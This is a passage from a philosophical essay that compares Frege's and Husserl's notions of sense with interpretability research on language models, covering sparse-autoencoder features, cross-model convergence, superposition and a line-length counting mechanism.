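
Here $b$ is a constant vector, each $d_i$ is a direction in the dictionary, and $f_i(h)$ is how active the matching feature is. Training pushes most of the $f_i$ to zero, so a few features account for each activation. Gurnee and colleagues used a variant of this method with 10 million features.

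Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained dictionaries of 131,000 features on the same part of Llama 3 8B and the same text, changing only the random starting values. The dictionaries shared only 30% of their features. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating a dictionary as a useful way to divide up the activations, not as a complete list of the features the model uses.

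The number of features also depends on the size of the autoencoder's dictionary, whereas an English word has the same senses however many a published dictionary lists. *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes feature splitting, in which one direction becomes several as the autoencoder's dictionary grows. The line count provides an example. Three features are active over roughly the same range of counts, but one responds to lines of any width, another mainly to wide lines, and the third mainly when the line is almost full.

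Splitting can result from optimizing the dictionary, so it may not reveal anything about the model. Dorrell (2026) proves in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* that an optimal dictionary never contains a feature that is active only when another one is. A feature for Venus would normally be active only when a feature for planets was, so an optimal dictionary might make the planet feature inactive for Venus. A researcher who took the features to be the model's senses might then wrongly conclude that the model doesn't represent Venus as a planet.

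These results are a good reason not to identify a sense with a single dictionary feature, but a dictionary is the researcher's tool, and the activation is the same whichever dictionary the researcher uses. Gurnee and colleagues found the curve for the line count through dictionary features, but they computed it by averaging activations, which requires no dictionary. Dictionaries of different sizes also divided up the curve in much the same way. More generally, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) reports that the features that recur across training runs carry most of the information that matters for the model's predictions. The others mostly respond to rare details of wording, and even they tend to lie in groups of dimensions that do recur.

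### Do different models agree?

If people can share a sense, different models should be able to share it too. In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar (2026) searched two Gemma models and Qwen3-4B for curves like the one for the line count. They tested other ordered quantities, including the depth of nested brackets, the indentation of code and the size of numbers. In all three models, the averages for bracket depth lay almost along a line, while those for the size of numbers formed no orderly curve.

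Indentation shows that equal information doesn't imply equal sense. Probes decode it with about 94% accuracy from all three models. But attention heads rearranged the distances between the averages far more in Qwen3-4B, where the top score was 0.80, than in the two Gemma models, where the top scores were 0.21 and 0.33. The models therefore seem to process indentation differently.

Other researchers compare models as a whole. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, according to which more capable models converge on a shared representation of the world, even if some learn from images and others from text. Gröger and colleagues re-examined the evidence in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), and *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) summarises their findings. The usual similarity scores tend to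 rise with model size even when the representations are not really similar. Gröger and colleagues corrected for this by shuffling the data to measure the scores expected by chance. After the correction, the overall arrangement of representations was not much more similar between larger models than between smaller ones. Larger models were still more similar in which items were close neighbours, but not in the exact distances between them.

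Some of the agreement doesn't come from learning. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports a similarity of 0.864 between models with random weights and only 0.612 between trained models, so the architecture alone can apparently make models look alike. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) argue that studies reach different conclusions partly because they use different criteria of agreement, which are related but not equally strict.

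If two models both place the evening star near dusk and Jupiter, they may present it in a similar way. That is some evidence for a shareable sense, but it again concerns similarity, not sameness. It also does not settle what the models represent. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) points out that two systems can organise information alike without any fact about that organisation determining its content. The models trained on Earth and Twin Earth are an extreme case. They agree perfectly, yet if externalists are right, the names they print refer to different men.

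Husserl requires less agreement in sense between two subjects than Frege does. Two people on opposite sides of the apple tree have different perceptual senses but perceive the same tree. Likewise, Claude and a human reader could both take a line to be nearly full without presenting it in the same way. Husserl requires a shared sense only when one of them puts the matter into words for the other to understand.

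### The parts of a thought

Frege thought that the sense of a sentence has parts, which can recur in other sentences. The sense of "is bright" contributes the same thing to "Venus is bright" and to "Mars is bright". An activation, by contrast, combines its features by adding them. Models also represent more features than they have dimensions, which researchers call superposition, so the features' directions can't all be perpendicular and they interfere slightly. The ripples in the line count are an example of this interference. They make the representation of 42 characters faintly resemble that of some much larger count, but nothing in the thought that a line has 42 characters corresponds to that resemblance.

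That resemblance is a fact about the vehicle, like a smudge on a printed page. Gurnee and colleagues found that the attention step largely ignores it. Addition causes a more serious problem, because a sum has no order:

$$\text{red} + \text{square} + \text{blue} + \text{circle} \;=\; \text{blue} + \text{square} + \text{red} + \text{circle}$$

If an activation contained only this sum, it would be the same for a picture of a red square and a blue circle as for a picture of a blue square and a red circle. This counts against Husserl as well as Frege, because a noematic sense has to assign each predicate to the right thing. Models avoid the problem by using binding tags and position codes. Assouel and colleagues found that when these fail, a model assigns colours to the wrong shapes.

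The decision to break a line shows how far addition can go. Late in the model, the number of characters remaining and the length of the next word lie along nearly perpendicular groups of dimensions, so adding them preserves both. If $i$ characters remain and the next word has $j$, the word fits when

$$i - j \ge 0$$

A single flat boundary then separates the cases where the word fits from those where it doesn't. Gurnee and colleagues applied a boundary of this kind to real text, and it predicted line breaks with a score of 0.91, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Remaining lengths and word lengths behave like the parts of a thought in that any remaining length can combine with any word length, and each contributes the same thing every time.

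In the model's sum, neither of the two lengths is predicated of the other. For Frege, a thought needs a part that is incomplete until another completes it, as "is bright" is until someone adds "Venus". Neither part of the sum is incomplete in this way. Husserl does not require Frege's structure for simple perception. Kidd explains that, for Husserl, the content of a perception can be part of the content of a judgement without itself having the form of a judgement. A sum with reliable tags could therefore have enough structure for a perceptual sense in Husserl's account, but it would not be a Fregean thought.

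### Checking a claim against the line

Husserl's perceptual senses can confirm or correct what someone already believes, a role that Frege's notion of sense does not cover. A person who sees the yellow front of a banana expects the back to be yellow too. If the back turns out to be green, seeing it corrects the expectation. Shim argues that the Fregean reading leaves out whatever makes this correction possible.

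A researcher could look for the same thing in the line count. Suppose a prompt says that every line has 60 characters when the lines have 40. The model then has a claim in words, which resembles Husserl's empty meaning, and a count made by reading the lines. If moving the count along its curve toward 60 made the model more likely to call the claim true, the count would partly function as a fulfilling sense. The experiment with "@@" is encouraging because it affected explicit comparisons of length as well as line breaks. The J-lens experiment on Sonnet 4.5 is less encouraging because the length the model reported diverged from the count it used to break lines.

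Even if the experiment succeeded, the count would be an unusually favourable case, because the line itself is in the model's input, whereas Venus is not. When a text-only model reads that Venus has no moon, it can compare the sentence only with other sentences or with what it learned from them. For Husserl, such a claim remains empty until someone sees how things are. Someone who drops consciousness from his account can keep the structure of a sense, but for most of what a text-only model writes about, nothing in the model could take the place of seeing.
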